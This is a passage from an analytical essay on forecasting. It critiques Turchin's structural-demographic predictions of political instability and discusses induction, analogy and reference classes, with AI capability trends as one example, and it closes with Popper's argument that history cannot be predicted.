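Turchin checked the tripling against data on wealth. Between 1983 and 2007, the share of households worth more than $1 million, after inflation, rose from 2.9 to 6.3 percent, and the share worth more than $5 million rose from 0.29 to 1.26 percent. He points out that the model's figure lies between these two increases. But calculating Ψ involves squaring the increase, so the first would multiply Ψ by about 5 and the second by about 19, and the estimate therefore depends heavily on who counts as elite.

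He also cites the number of candidates for Congress, which rose by more than half between 2000 and 2010, from 1,424 to 2,205. Most of the increase came after 2008, when there were 1,545 candidates. The number fell to 1,962 in 2012.

### The forecast and its assessment

*Nature* had asked several scientists for their forecasts for the decade. Turchin (2020), in *The Science behind My Forecast for 2020*, recalls that he already had a working model of the United States and that its results scared him. The journal gave him little space, so he left the details for the 2013 paper, where he reported that Ψ had started to rise after 1980 and had risen very rapidly since 2000. He expected it to keep rising until 2020, because the number of Americans in their twenties would not peak until 2017 or 2018 and demand for labour would stay weak. He expected weak demand partly because of the Kondratiev cycle,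 a supposed wave in economic growth that lasts several decades and is unrelated to structural-demographic theory.

Turchin and Andrey Korotayev, a Russian scholar who works on the same theory, assessed the forecast in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade* (2020). They used two measures from the Cross-National Time-Series Data Archive, a commercial database that counts political events by country and year. An anti-government demonstration is a peaceful gathering of at least 100 people whose main purpose is to oppose the government or its policies. A riot is a violent demonstration or clash of more than 100 people. The archive also counts purges, revolutions and major government crises, but these are too rare in rich democracies to show a trend.

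In both the United States and Britain, demonstrations and riots had fallen to very low numbers by 2010 and then rose about tenfold. The data ended in 2018, and Turchin and Korotayev finished their analysis in January 2020, so that summer's protests over the police killing of George Floyd did not affect the result. They concluded that the models had accurately predicted events in both countries. This is generous for Britain, because *Modeling Social Pressures Toward Political Instability in the United Kingdom after 1960* (Ortmans, Mazzeo and colleagues, 2017) presented the British model seven years after the forecast, when much of the rise had already happened.

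The forecast deserves credit for going against the trend. Violent unrest in these countries had been declining for 25 to 40 years, and the psychologist Steven Pinker argued in a widely read 2011 book that violence had fallen in both the long and the short run. Anyone who extended the decline in unrest would have wrongly predicted more calm, and a forecast of no change would also have been wrong.

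But a forecast based on the past average would have got the direction right. By 2010 unrest was far below its usual level since the Second World War, so a return to normal meant a rise. Turchin and Korotayev did not score this baseline or any other, nor did they compare their forecast with other teams' models of state failure.

The tenfold rise also makes the forecast look more exact than it was. Turchin had not predicted how much unrest would grow, so an increase of 50 percent would have counted as growing instability too. He had not tied any level of Ψ to a probability or a number of riots.

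Turchin and Korotayev scored their own forecast, using measures they picked after the fact. In the United States, peaceful demonstrations were five times as common as riots after 2010, whereas riots had dominated in the 1960s, and it is debatable whether a peaceful march is a sign of instability. But riots alone also rose about tenfold, which weakens the objection to counting peaceful marches.

The quality of the counts is a bigger worry. The archive relies heavily on newspaper reports, and its compilers acknowledge various biases. Turchin and Korotayev therefore compared its counts of American riots with those in Turchin's own database and found similar broad trends from 1920 to 2010. The comparison ends just as the rise begins, so part of the increase could still have come from changes in how newspapers reported events or how the archive's staff collected them.

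### Too many countries

Unrest also rose in France, Italy and Spain. The original forecast mentioned western Europe, but nobody had built a structural-demographic model for any of these three countries. Turchin and Korotayev found the similarity after 2010 remarkable and saw it as further support.

The similarity could equally be evidence against their explanation, which requires slow pressures inside five countries with different wages, debts and age structures to reach a dangerous level in the same few years. A shared cause seems more likely, such as the 2008 financial crisis and the spending cuts that followed, or the spread of smartphones, which made protests easier to organize. Ψ includes public debt, so it would reflect part of a financial crisis, but Turchin and Korotayev acknowledge that it leaves out influences from abroad, such as a jump in world food prices or a revolution in a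 similar country.

The American record before 2010 also fits the theory poorly. Turchin could calculate Ψ only from 1958, when pollsters first asked about trust in government. The largest wave of riots between then and 2010 came in the late 1960s, well before Ψ began to rise. Ψ then rose for thirty years while unrest stayed low. Pressure may take time to produce unrest, as a defender of the theory could argue, but if the delay can last thirty years, a rising Ψ doesn't give a forecaster reason to expect unrest in the next ten.

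### The 50-year cycle

A much simpler argument does point to 2020. In the 2012 article, Turchin analysed 1,590 violent political events in the United States since 1780, mostly riots, lynchings and terrorist attacks. Besides a very long wave, he found peaks around 1870, 1920 and 1970. If the fifty-year interval continues, the next peak is due in 2020.

He calls this the "fathers-and-sons" cycle. People who live through a civil war or similar conflict come to want peace more than almost anything else, and they keep the peace while they are in charge. Their children grow up without that experience, and if the original causes are still there, violence returns after about two generations, or 40 to 60 years.

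Turchin says the cycle is not part of structural-demographic theory. It appears in Roman and French history but not in Chinese history, and the United States had no peak around 1820, which Turchin attributes to unusually good conditions at the time. The three American peaks give only two intervals. Robin Hanson, the economist who divided world growth into exponential phases, considered the evidence on his blog Overcoming Bias before 2020 and said it mildly raised his expectation of unrest around that year, which seems about right.

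Turchin and Korotayev left the cycle out of their assessment because they wanted a simple model. They said that the 2010 forecast had come from Ψ alone and that the cycle would only have strengthened it. But in his letter to *Nature*, Turchin mentioned the three earlier spikes and said another could be due around 2020. The Lexington Institute's *Is America Entering A Period Of Political Instability?* summarized his view as a spike every 50 years or so, with the next one due in the coming decade.

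So Ψ and the cycle gave the same forecast, and the events of the decade are not evidence for one over the other. Turchin and Korotayev warn against predicting the next outbreak by counting the years since the last one, but here that method would have given the right answer, and a more precise date than Ψ did.

### Past crises as evidence

Turchin and Korotayev treat the forecast as an addition to the evidence from past crises. They say that researchers have tested the theory in detail on at least twenty of these, from the fall of the Roman Republic to the Russian Revolution. They admit that Goldstone's first tests were partly circular, because he had used some of the same data to build the theory, but later researchers brought new data. They use the term "retrodiction" for predicting past events that the theory's developers did not know about, and compare it to the way geologists and astronomers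 work. When Vice asked Turchin whether he felt validated by the events of 2020, he said that the theory had been validated, not he, and that nobody could have been certain.

Retrodiction is a respectable method, but nearly all the cases on their list are crises. A researcher who starts from a revolution and looks back will usually find hardship, rivalry and debt. Testing how well these conditions predict revolutions also requires studying countries that had all three but no revolution. The list does include Britain during Chartism, the mass movement for the vote in the 1830s and 1840s, which ended without a revolution. Hoyer (2025) has since studied several societies that came under such pressure, experienced the first violence and then reformed in time.

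These cases are useful to a reformer but make forecasting harder. If a high Ψ can end in either civil war or reform, a forecaster needs to know how often each happens, and the theory doesn't yet provide that. Turchin and Goldstone seem to have been well aware of this gap before the 2020 assessment. *Linking “Micro” to “Macro” Models of State Breakdown* (2017), which they wrote with the mathematical biologist Sergey Gavrilets, lists unsolved problems in forecasting crises. One is how to tell when a state that still looks stable has become dangerously unstable, which Ψ is supposed to reveal.

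### A test on Poland

The most thorough outside test of the model is *Political Stress Index of Poland* (Stachowiak and Pasek, 2025), which applied it to Polish data going back to 1950. Both researchers were initially well disposed to the model and accepted that it had predicted American unrest. In their results, Ψ rose steeply through the 1970s and 1980s and peaked as communism fell.

They then examined what was driving it. MMP had hardly changed, which is implausible for a country where millions of workers joined the Solidarity trade union. Debt had grown tenfold. EMP had grown almost 200-fold because elites in the model had grown to 93 percent of the population. The equation for *e* even allows values above 100 percent or below zero. They had also left out distrust because there were no reliable polls under communism.

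For recent decades, Stachowiak and Pasek could count the elites directly, using official figures on managers, doctors, lawyers, professors and similar groups. The result was very different from the model's. Neither version of Ψ predicted serious unrest, and the version based on real data declined slightly after 2010, while Polish politics became bitterly polarized and large crowds marched against new limits on abortion. They suggest that Ψ may suit revolutions and civil wars but not milder conflicts over values. If so, it was odd for Turchin and Korotayev to test it on demonstrations.

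They also found that Turchin used two values of *μ*₀ in his 2013 paper, 0.002 for the nineteenth century and 0.1 for the twentieth, with little explanation. In one of their trials, the elites' share grew by 3 percent over 25 years with the lower value and fourfold with the higher one. Ψ depends on the square of that share, so the same wages would raise Ψ by 6 percent with the lower value and sixteenfold with the higher one. Turchin had written, correctly, that *μ*₀ affects only the size of the swings in elite numbers and not their timing, but that size determines whether elites dominate Ψ or barely affect it.

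The American model also doesn't account for emigration. Poland had a second bulge of people in their twenties around 2006, just after it joined the European Union, and many of them left for jobs abroad. Young Americans have fewer places to go. A forecaster who applied the American model to Poland would have counted these emigrants as a source of pressure after they had left the country.

Stachowiak and Pasek still think the model has some predictive power. They propose keeping the equation for *e*, with an upper limit, and interpreting *e* as resentment that builds up over years of poor pay. But they say the model needs fundamental revision before its agreement with history stops looking like a "just-so story". The Polish case suggests that a good fit to a past crisis is weak evidence for Ψ, since the model fitted 1989 very well even though its description of Polish society was badly wrong.

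### Violence since 2020

By the time the assessment appeared in August 2020, the United States had seen its largest protests in decades. In a postscript, Turchin and Korotayev treated George Floyd's death as a trigger and the pandemic as a shock that worsened existing pressures. Past periods of this kind had typically lasted 10 to 15 years, so they expected the turbulence to continue for years, and in January 2021 a crowd stormed the Capitol.

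Turchin had meanwhile said more clearly than most theorists of history what would count against his theory. After several people challenged him to give numbers, *A Quantitative Prediction for Political Violence in the 2020s* (January 2017) forecast that American political violence would exceed two thresholds in a five-year period, 100 fatal events and 5 deaths per million people. He wrote that the theory was wrong if violence did not exceed these thresholds by 2025.

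Nine years later, Turchin (2026) announced in *Revisiting a 2017 Prediction* that the forecast had come true, because the latest five-year period had just passed 100 events. He did not mention the threshold for deaths.

The latest 100 events in Seshat's public *US Political Violence Database*, which Turchin's team maintains, run from October 2020 to July 2025 and list 353 deaths in total. That is about 1 per million people, a fifth of what he had predicted. In 2017 he had warned that doctors now save more people with gunshot wounds, and that a single very large attack can distort the death rate. But better medical care would explain the gap only if doctors were saving four of every five people who would once have died. By his own rule, the theory failed the test on deaths, though it passed the other one.

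Even the test that the forecast passed is doubtful. Of the 100 events, 5 are riots, 2 are lynchings and 7 are assassinations. The other 86 are classed as terrorism, which the database defines broadly enough to include most mass shootings. The database lists the murder of four University of Idaho students in 2022, for which no political motive has emerged. Turchin's 2012 article defined political instability as violent conflict between groups, and murders by a lone killer do not fit that definition well.

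Mass shootings had also been rising for years before Turchin chose his threshold. In a comment under the 2017 post, the reader Mike Alexander used a separate list of shootings to estimate that such attacks were already happening about 70 times every five years, up from 30 in the two decades before 2011. Extending that trend would have put the count above 100 without any theory of elites.

The database appears to list one shooting in Jacksonville twice, and it omits the murder of the Minnesota legislator Melissa Hortman and her husband in June 2025. Its compilers describe the entries since 2010 as a work in progress. The count is so close to the threshold that a few decisions about what to include could change the result.

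Turchin finds it interesting that individuals now commit most of the violence. Clionadh Raleigh interprets it differently. She founded ACLED, the conflict-monitoring project that supplied more than half of the 100 events. In September 2025 she told ASIS International, an association of security professionals, that the perpetrators and victims of such attacks are "not partisan or even coherently political". If she is right, the count measures something other than the pressure of angry masses and frustrated elites.

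Other evidence since then fits the theory better. *One of the few forecasters to predict violence and chaos in 2020* (Hogg, March 2024) repeated the *Financial Times*'s observation that the assassinations and lynchings Turchin had expected had not happened. Four months later a gunman wounded Donald Trump at a rally, and in December another killed the head of a large health insurer. After the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, the Stimson Center's *Is America Headed for Revolution?* (2025) described rising threats against officials and a surge in extremist attacks. Liberal Currents' 2026 commentary *The Return of Political Violence* put political violence far below the level of America's worst periods but likened the trends to the beginnings of those periods. Political violence in the United States has increased, as Turchin said it would, but lynchings remain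 rare and the increase so far is much smaller than he expected in 2017.

His team is now preparing models of twelve more countries and plans to publish forecasts from them for the coming decades. These would be a much better test than the 2010 forecast. Ψ had been calculated beforehand for only one country, so nobody could check whether unrest rose more where Ψ had risen more. A forecaster could rank the twelve countries by Ψ in advance and see whether those under the most pressure become the most violent. This comparison would still work if something else raised unrest everywhere at once.

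## Induction and analogy: what each approach assumes about the past

Turchin followed American wages, debt and elite numbers over decades, and he also compared the country's situation with some twenty earlier crises. Most forecasters rely mainly on one of these methods. A forecaster who extrapolates may have fifty yearly values of a country's output, all produced under much the same circumstances, while one who applies a theory of history may have a handful of empires that differed in many ways, with one outcome each.

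In enumerative induction, we infer that a regularity seen in past instances will continue in new ones. In analogical inference, we infer that two cases alike in some respects are alike in a further one. Philosophers have long studied both, and some of the problems they found cause practical trouble for forecasters.

### From Hume to "grue"

In 1739 the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked what entitles us to expect the next loaf of bread to nourish us because earlier loaves did. In Henderson's reconstruction of the argument in *The Problem of Induction*, this inference depends on the assumption that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. We can't prove this assumption by logic, because we can suppose without contradiction that the course of nature changes. We can't prove it from experience either, because arguing that it will keep working since it always has relies on the assumption itself.

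Hume's problem applies equally to eclipse predictions and to Spengler's, so it gives no reason to trust one less than the other. Ćirković and Walker (2021), in *Induction Ain't What It Used to Be*, give a reason to doubt some predictions more than others. They compare a forecast from 1945 that Halley's Comet would return in 1986 with a forecast from 2020 that it will return on 28 July 2061. Both look 41 years ahead, and the later one uses better science. They still think it deserves less confidence, because by 2061 many more countries and companies will be able to knock the comet off course. In their view, the world becomes less predictable as more of it comes under deliberate control. But people also use control to keep things steady, as with a thermostat, which makes a room's temperature next January easier to forecast.

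The philosopher Nelson Goodman found a different problem in the 1950s. He defined a thing as "grue" if it is green and first examined before a certain future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the first statement implies that emeralds first examined after the date will be green, and the second implies that they will be blue. Even someone who is sure that the future will resemble the past must therefore decide in what respect it will.

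Goodman argued that whether a colour word's definition has to mention a date depends on the language one starts with. Most people would reject "grue" as contrived because its definition mentions one, but people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", which swaps blue and green, would need a date to define "green".

### Curves that agree about the past

Forecasters face Goodman's problem whenever two curves fit the same data but give different forecasts, as Roodman's hyperbola and Hanson's exponential phases do. Choosing the simpler curve is of limited help, because which one looks simpler depends on the chart. Exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic chart, while von Foerster's hyperbola is very nearly a straight line on a chart of one divided by population.

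The dispute over METR's time horizons is a recent example. METR had fitted an S-shaped curve as a check and found that its inflection point, the date when growth stops speeding up, lay far in the future. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* fitted an S-curve to 15 leading models released up to November 2025 and put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, already in the past. The curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. That comparison is unfair to METR, as the paper more or less acknowledges, because the S-curve was fitted to minimize this error, while METR had minimized the error in the logarithm of the time horizon.

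Later data ruled out this particular S-curve. Such a curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. In June 2025 the best public models had horizons of about two hours or less, so the curve could never rise much above four hours. Even the lower bound of METR's confidence interval for early 2026 was higher than that. But an S-curve with a later inflection point would still fit the data. New data can rule out many curves and still leave others that give different forecasts for next year.

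The paper also proposes a model that is harder to dismiss. It treats an AI system's capability as the product of several technologies, each of which follows its own S-curve. If three technologies grow at the same rate, the total grows at three times that rate. As they level off one by one, the total grows at twice the rate, then at the single rate, and then stops growing. The total looks exponential for as long as new technologies keep arriving as old ones level off. The paper fits two components, the base model and its training in step-by-step reasoning, and puts their inflection points in November 2024 and June 2026. METR still found exponential growth in some capabilities in its November 2026 update, which could mean that the paper's model is wrong or that a third technology has arrived.

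According to one paper, the data alone cannot rule out either continued exponential growth or a plateau. To choose between them, a forecaster needs a view on whether breakthroughs will keep coming.

### What makes a past case relevant

An argument from analogy starts with a known case, the source, and draws a conclusion about another, the target. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that the other planets, like the Earth, orbit the sun, turn on their axes and, in several cases, have moons. He therefore thought it not unreasonable to suppose that they might be inhabited too.

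Counting similarities can be a misleading way to judge an argument from analogy, because an extra similarity can weaken the argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the example of microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggest that Mars might support simple life. Mars today resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did, but the warmer Mars is the better candidate because cold makes it harder for life to survive.

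The British philosopher Mary Hesse proposed three requirements for arguments by analogy in 1966. The source and target must share observable features. In the source, those features must be causally connected to the feature the forecaster wants to infer. The target must not be known to lack anything essential to that connection. Reid's argument is weak on the causal requirement because nobody knew of a causal link between having a moon and having inhabitants.

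The causal requirement is probably too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" in his laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its ability to melt metal. He knew that metal points attracted the fluid and guessed that they would attract lightning too. He was right, though he knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and attraction to metal points.

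Paul Bartha, a philosopher at the University of British Columbia, therefore allows other kinds of connection, such as a strong statistical one. He requires that the forecaster be able to state clearly how the shared features are connected to the outcome in the source, and that there be no good reason to deny that the same connection could hold in the target. Differences between the source and the target matter only if they affect that connection, but a single difference that does can defeat the argument.

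Spengler's comparison of Alexander with Napoleon fails the first condition, because he never showed how a culture's age produces its conquerors. Collins's comparison of the Soviet Union with earlier empires meets it, since he explained how distant commitments use up a state's resources. It meets the second less clearly, because no earlier overextended empire had nuclear weapons, which discourage invasion however long the border is. A defender could reply that Collins's mechanism depends on the cost of those commitments, and that the Soviet army was still expensive despite nuclear weapons. The disagreement would then be about what causes collapse, which is more useful to debate than how closely the Soviet Union resembled Rome.

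An argument that meets Bartha's conditions shows only that its conclusion is worth investigating, not how probable it is. In public debate, people claim far more than this for many historical analogies.

### Each method relies on the other

Aristotle illustrated argument from a past case with a political forecast. He argued that Athens would be wrong to fight its neighbour Thebes, because Thebes had suffered from fighting its own neighbours, the Phocians. He first inferred from the earlier war that fighting neighbours is harmful, then applied that rule to Athens. The first step is an induction from a single case. Someone who distrusts extrapolation and turns to historical examples is therefore still assuming a regularity, usually from much less data.

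Extrapolation depends on comparisons in much the same way. When Farmer and Lafond forecast the cost of solar modules, they estimated the likely error partly from their whole sample of technologies, assuming that solar power resembled transistors and industrial chemicals in the relevant respects. Even a forecaster who uses a single series assumes that the coming decades will resemble the sampled ones in whatever drives the trend. American demographers in the 1930s made that assumption without stating it, and the baby boom proved it wrong.

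Both methods need some reason to think that a regularity extends to the new case. In *A Material Theory of Induction*, the philosopher of science John Norton (2003) argues that this reason is always a fact about the subject matter and never a general rule of reasoning, a view he summarizes as "All induction is local." He compares two inferences with the same form. A chemist finds that some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C and concludes that all bismuth does. Someone else finds that some samples of wax melt at 91°C and concludes the same about all wax. The conclusion about bismuth is safe because bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally share their physical properties, whereas "wax" is a name for many different mixtures.

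Norton (2022), in *A Material Defense of Inductive Inference*, adds the case of Marie Curie, who isolated a tenth of a gram of radium chloride and then described the crystals of radium chloride in general. Nineteenth-century chemists had already found that each crystalline substance generally has one characteristic form. They had found no similar rule about where a substance is located, so Curie did not also conclude that all radium chloride is in Paris.

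According to *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?*, such a fact gives us reason to believe that the observed sample represents the cases we want to know about. A chemist can check this by testing more bismuth, but a forecaster cannot collect a sample from 2060, so a long-run forecast depends more heavily on the supporting facts. Population forecasts have good supporting facts for a few decades ahead, but no comparable fact fixes the birth rate in 2100.

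Norton also thinks his theory escapes Hume's problem, because it doesn't assume that nature is uniform. Kelly (2010), in *Hume, Norton, and Induction Without Rules*, disagrees. Kelly argues that if every induction relies on a fact learned by an earlier induction, nobody could have made the first one. People would have known only what they had observed and what follows from it logically, and they couldn't have worked out from this which observations to generalize. Norton had already suggested that the chain of justification might end harmlessly in plain facts of experience, and said that nobody had shown otherwise, but Kelly thinks such facts are too weak to justify an induction.

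Kelly seems to be right that Norton has not answered Hume, but forecasters, unlike the first person to reason inductively, already know a great deal. Another of Kelly's points matters more to them. He cites the philosopher Marc Lange's work on astronomers and ecologists who reasonably extended a pattern while knowing almost nothing about its cause. Farmer and Lafond's backtest similarly showed that cost trends tended to persist, but not why. Norton could call that result itself a local fact. But a forecaster who knows only that a trend has persisted doesn't know which changes would end it.

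Norton also applies his theory to analogies. Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the moon, just beyond the advancing edge of sunlight, and concluded that they were mountaintops. The inference worked because light casts shadows the same way on the moon and on Earth. Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, accepts this example but says that in many analogies nobody yet knows of a law covering both cases. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought that atoms might emit light as tuning forks emit sound, so they looked for whole-number ratios between the frequencies. The idea was reasonable, but they had no independent evidence of a shared law, and it turned out to be wrong.

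Most analogies between historical periods lack a theory that covers both cases. Historians have no theory that applies to both Rome and the United States as optics applies to both the Earth and the moon, so a comparison between them is better treated as a hypothesis to test.

### Choosing the reference class

Suppose someone in 1980 wanted to estimate the probability that the Soviet Union would break up within fifty years. They could find similar states and count how many had broken up. Most of the great empires of 1900 had gone by 1980, which suggests a high probability, but no state with nuclear weapons had ever broken up, which suggests a low one. The Soviet Union belonged to both groups, and to many others. The set of cases a forecaster treats as comparable is called a reference class, and the difficulty of justifying one choice of class over another is the reference class problem.

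Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of AI, have argued over this problem for years, mostly about how fast advanced AI might change the world. *Model Combination and Adjustment*, a post on LessWrong, sets out their positions. An "outside view" predicts from the record of similar cases and ignores the details of the present one, while an "inside view" works through those details. Both accept that outside views do well when a publisher estimates how long an ordinary textbook will take, but they disagree about how well such views work for unprecedented events.

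Hanson prefers outside views even there. He says people invent new mechanisms and theories far too easily and can test them only on familiar matters. For distant questions, he argues, they should rely on concepts that have already proved useful: "Far is just the wrong place to try new things." This is part of the case for predicting the next economic jump from the earlier jumps to farming and industry.

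Yudkowsky says that outside views fail when the underlying causes change, because everyone picks a different reference class and gets a different answer, which he calls "reference class tennis". He also thinks the answers are too precise, and that nobody should claim to know, for example, that the next phase of growth will have a doubling time of between a month and a year. He would instead reason about causes and draw only loose conclusions, and only where the considerations point strongly one way.

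Yudkowsky is right about the false precision, particularly since Hanson's pattern contains only two transitions. But people who reason about causes also disagree with one another, and an outsider has less to check in Yudkowsky's approach. Hanson's test is a sensible way to filter concepts, although a concept that works on familiar questions may still fail on unfamiliar ones.

The post's example of a successful inside view shows how hard it is to settle the dispute from the record. Processor speeds stopped rising at their old rate around 2004, as an engineer who understood heat and energy use could have expected. When a reader asked whether anyone had predicted this, a researcher looked into it and reported in the comments that the chip industry had warned in its planning documents of serious obstacles in about 2003–2005. But he found nobody who had predicted that the obstacles would stop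 progress, and the industry's published targets for chip speed stayed far too high until 2007.

The post recommends using several reference classes, weighting them by relevance and then adjusting for known details. A simple mathematical argument supports combining classes. If one class gives a probability of 0.1 and another gives 0.6, their average is 0.35. If the event happens, the separate forecasts have Brier scores of 0.81 and 0.16, which average 0.485, and the combined forecast scores 0.4225. If it doesn't happen, the separate scores average 0.185 and the combined forecast scores 0.1225. The combined score is lower, and so better, by 0.0625 either way. A forecaster who doesn't know which class is right should therefore expect to do better by averaging the two than by picking one at random, though averaging can't help if both classes leave out the cause that matters.

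### Two cases out of three

Even when forecasters agree on a reference class, it usually contains very few cases. Suppose three countries have been in a situation like the present one, and two of them had revolutions. The obvious estimate of the underlying rate is 67 percent, but three cases are compatible with almost any rate.

The usual way to calculate a 95 percent interval is to find the low and high rates at which the observed result would be very unlikely. Two or more revolutions in three cases would happen only about 2.5 percent of the time if the true rate were 9.4 percent, as would two or fewer if it were 99.2 percent. The interval therefore runs from about 9 to 99 percent.

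A forecaster still has to give one probability for the next case, and with so few cases that probability depends mostly on what she believed beforehand. In the table, the open-minded forecaster starts by treating every rate of revolution as equally likely, while the sceptic starts as if she had already seen ten cases with two revolutions.

| Record | 95% interval for the rate | Open-minded forecast | Sceptic's forecast |
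|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 9–99% | 60% | 31% |
| 20 of 30 | 47–83% | 66% | 55% |
| 200 of 300 | 61–72% | 67% | 65% |

These figures also assume that the cases are independent and that the forecaster found them without knowing how they ended. Neither is usually true. The revolutions of 1989 encouraged one another, and people remember a crisis better if a revolution followed.

A long series has a similar weakness that is easier to miss, because the extra data make the trend look well established but provide little evidence about whether it will last. Fifty yearly values are fifty observations of ordinary shocks, but they may contain no regime change. By the same calculation, fifty years without one are compatible with a yearly chance of anything from 0 to 7 percent. At 7 percent a year, at least one regime change in the next fifty years is about 97 percent likely. Someone who starts by treating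 every yearly chance as equally likely would put that probability at about a half.

### Structured analogies

People who reason from a few past cases can at least do so systematically. Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong, who study forecasting methods, tested one way of doing this in *Structured analogies for forecasting* (2007). They gave experts descriptions of eight real conflicts, including a hostile takeover bid and a dispute between two countries over river water, and asked them to pick the parties' actual decision from a list.

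Some experts simply gave their judgement. Others listed as many similar past conflicts as they could, rated how similar each was, and noted which of the possible decisions its outcome matched. An administrator then used the decision matched to the highest-rated conflict as the forecast, and the expert could not overrule it.

| Method | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| Choosing at random | 28% |
| Experts' unaided judgement | 32% |
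| Structured analogies | 46% |
| Structured analogies from experts with two or more cases and direct experience of the closest | 60% |

Forecasts by unaided experts closed about 6 percent of the gap between chance and a perfect score, and forecasts made with structured analogies closed 25 percent. Letting experts work together did not improve their accuracy.

This is some of the best evidence that past cases can help a forecaster, but it comes from only eight conflicts, so a few unusual ones could have changed the results a lot. The 60 percent figure may also partly reflect the experts or the conflicts rather than the method, because people can more easily recall two close cases when a conflict is of a common type. Most importantly, the forecasts concerned particular decisions and did not look decades ahead. Nobody has direct experience of two industrial revolutions in the way that a labour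 negotiator may have experience of a dozen strikes.

### Is AI a normal technology?

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use an analogy of this larger kind in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with earlier general-purpose technologies (ones that affect most of the economy), such as electricity and the internet. Electricity changed nearly everything, so a technology that is "normal" in their sense can still have large effects. They expect AI's effects to be comparable but to take decades.

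Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a technology has to pass through several stages. Researchers invent methods, companies turn them into products, people start using the products, and organizations rearrange their work to take advantage of them. For example, factory owners who replaced a central steam engine with one electric motor gained little. The large gains came when they put a small motor on each machine, redesigned the building around the flow of work and retrained the staff, which took about forty years. Narayanan and Kapoor think the later stages will also limit how quickly AI spreads, especially in fields such as medicine, where mistakes are dangerous and regulators are careful.

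People who forecast from capability trends expect faster change. In March 2025 METR predicted that within five years AI systems could automate many software tasks that take a person a month. That forecast is well on track, since even at the slowest of the growth rates METR and others have estimated, a 12-hour time horizon in early 2026 would reach a work month by early 2028.

But METR's forecast and Narayanan and Kapoor's could both be right, because they concern different quantities, and this is the best point in favor of the analogy. A trend in what AI can do on a test does not by itself predict how fast hospitals, courts or factories will change. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a model can pass the bar exam without being able to do a lawyer's job. The gap Naam found between benchmark tasks and companies' own work supports their point.

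Those who trust the trends can use Bartha's second condition to make an equally good point, that a capable enough AI system could help with the very step that slowed earlier technologies. Electricity spread slowly because people had to work out how to use it, and an electric motor could not help them redesign a factory. An AI system could help to redesign an organization, write its software and train its staff. Some causes of delay would remain, since regulators can still insist on long trials and competitors may be unwilling to share data.

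The historical cases also allow more than one forecast. Steam power had little effect on British productivity until about sixty years after James Watt patented his engine in 1769. Electricity took about forty years, and the microprocessor, invented in 1971, about twenty-five. The average is a little over forty years, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. But each delay was roughly two thirds as long as the one before, and extending that trend gives about sixteen years for AI. If we count from the first electronic computers of the 1940s instead of the microprocessor, the last delay becomes about fifty years and the downward trend disappears.

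Neither calculation deserves much weight, because there are only three cases and the starting date is disputed. The mechanism behind the long delays is easier to test. Software companies face few of the safety rules that slow hospitals, and their work is what current AI systems do best. If the analogy with electricity holds, even these companies should take many years to reorganize around AI. If they do it in two or three, with AI systems doing much of the reorganizing, then that mechanism no longer applies, at least in that industry.

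## The argument that the course of history cannot be predicted

Extrapolation and analogy both work only if some regularity continues. Karl Popper, an Austrian-born philosopher of science, argued that nobody could have good grounds for expecting this of human history as a whole, because people keep learning things that change what they do, and they can't know in advance what they will learn.

Karl Popper gave the argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). "Historicism" was his name for the view that the social sciences should aim to predict history, and can do so by finding its laws, patterns or trends. Popper was briefly a communist in his youth. *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, Vaden Masrani's essay defending Popper's argument, quotes an interview in which Popper called the doctrine a trap. By its reasoning, if science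 had shown that socialism was inevitable, anyone who resisted it shared the blame for the deaths along the way, and everyone had a duty to help bring it about.

The core of the argument is short:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

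Popper concluded that no theory of history could ever predict as physics does. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, illustrates this with Thomas Malthus, who expected population to outgrow the food supply and cause mass starvation. Malthus could not know what people would later learn about farming and birth control.

The argument depends mainly on the claim about future knowledge. Popper found this claim convincing in itself, and he illustrated it with a story that the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre retells in *After Virtue*. Someone in the Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. When a listener asks what a wheel is, he describes a rim, spokes and a hub, then realizes that he has just invented the wheel himself and nobody is going to invent it later.

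Popper also had a formal proof, for which he credited a private communication from Alan Turing. *Can we predict the future course of history?* reports its conclusion that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results. As a simpler example of the difficulty, suppose an engineer builds a computer that predicts at noon whether it will print "yes" or "no" at one o'clock, and then always prints the opposite. Its prediction will always be wrong. Another computer could observe the first and predict its output correctly, but humanity as a whole has no outside observer. Still, even if a predictor must fail on some questions about itself, it may succeed on others, including the ones that matter.

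Popper immediately added that his argument ruled out predicting history only to the extent that new knowledge influences it. He said that social scientists could still predict that "certain developments will take place under certain conditions".

### Laws and trends

Popper's other argument against historicism is that it treats trends as laws, which he thought was its central mistake. A law states that a certain result follows whenever certain conditions hold. A trend is a fact about what happened in a particular place over a particular period, and it continues only while the conditions behind it last. Popper wrote that historicists could not "imagine a change in the conditions of change".

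In *Philosophy and Ideology*, a book about Polish Marxism, Jordan (1963) argues that when a scientist deduces an outcome from a law and a set of initial conditions, the prediction tests the law, so success counts in its favour. A correct extrapolation of a trend, by contrast, shows only that the trend continued. If Western civilization collapses one day, that will not vindicate Toynbee, because nothing in his system logically implied it.

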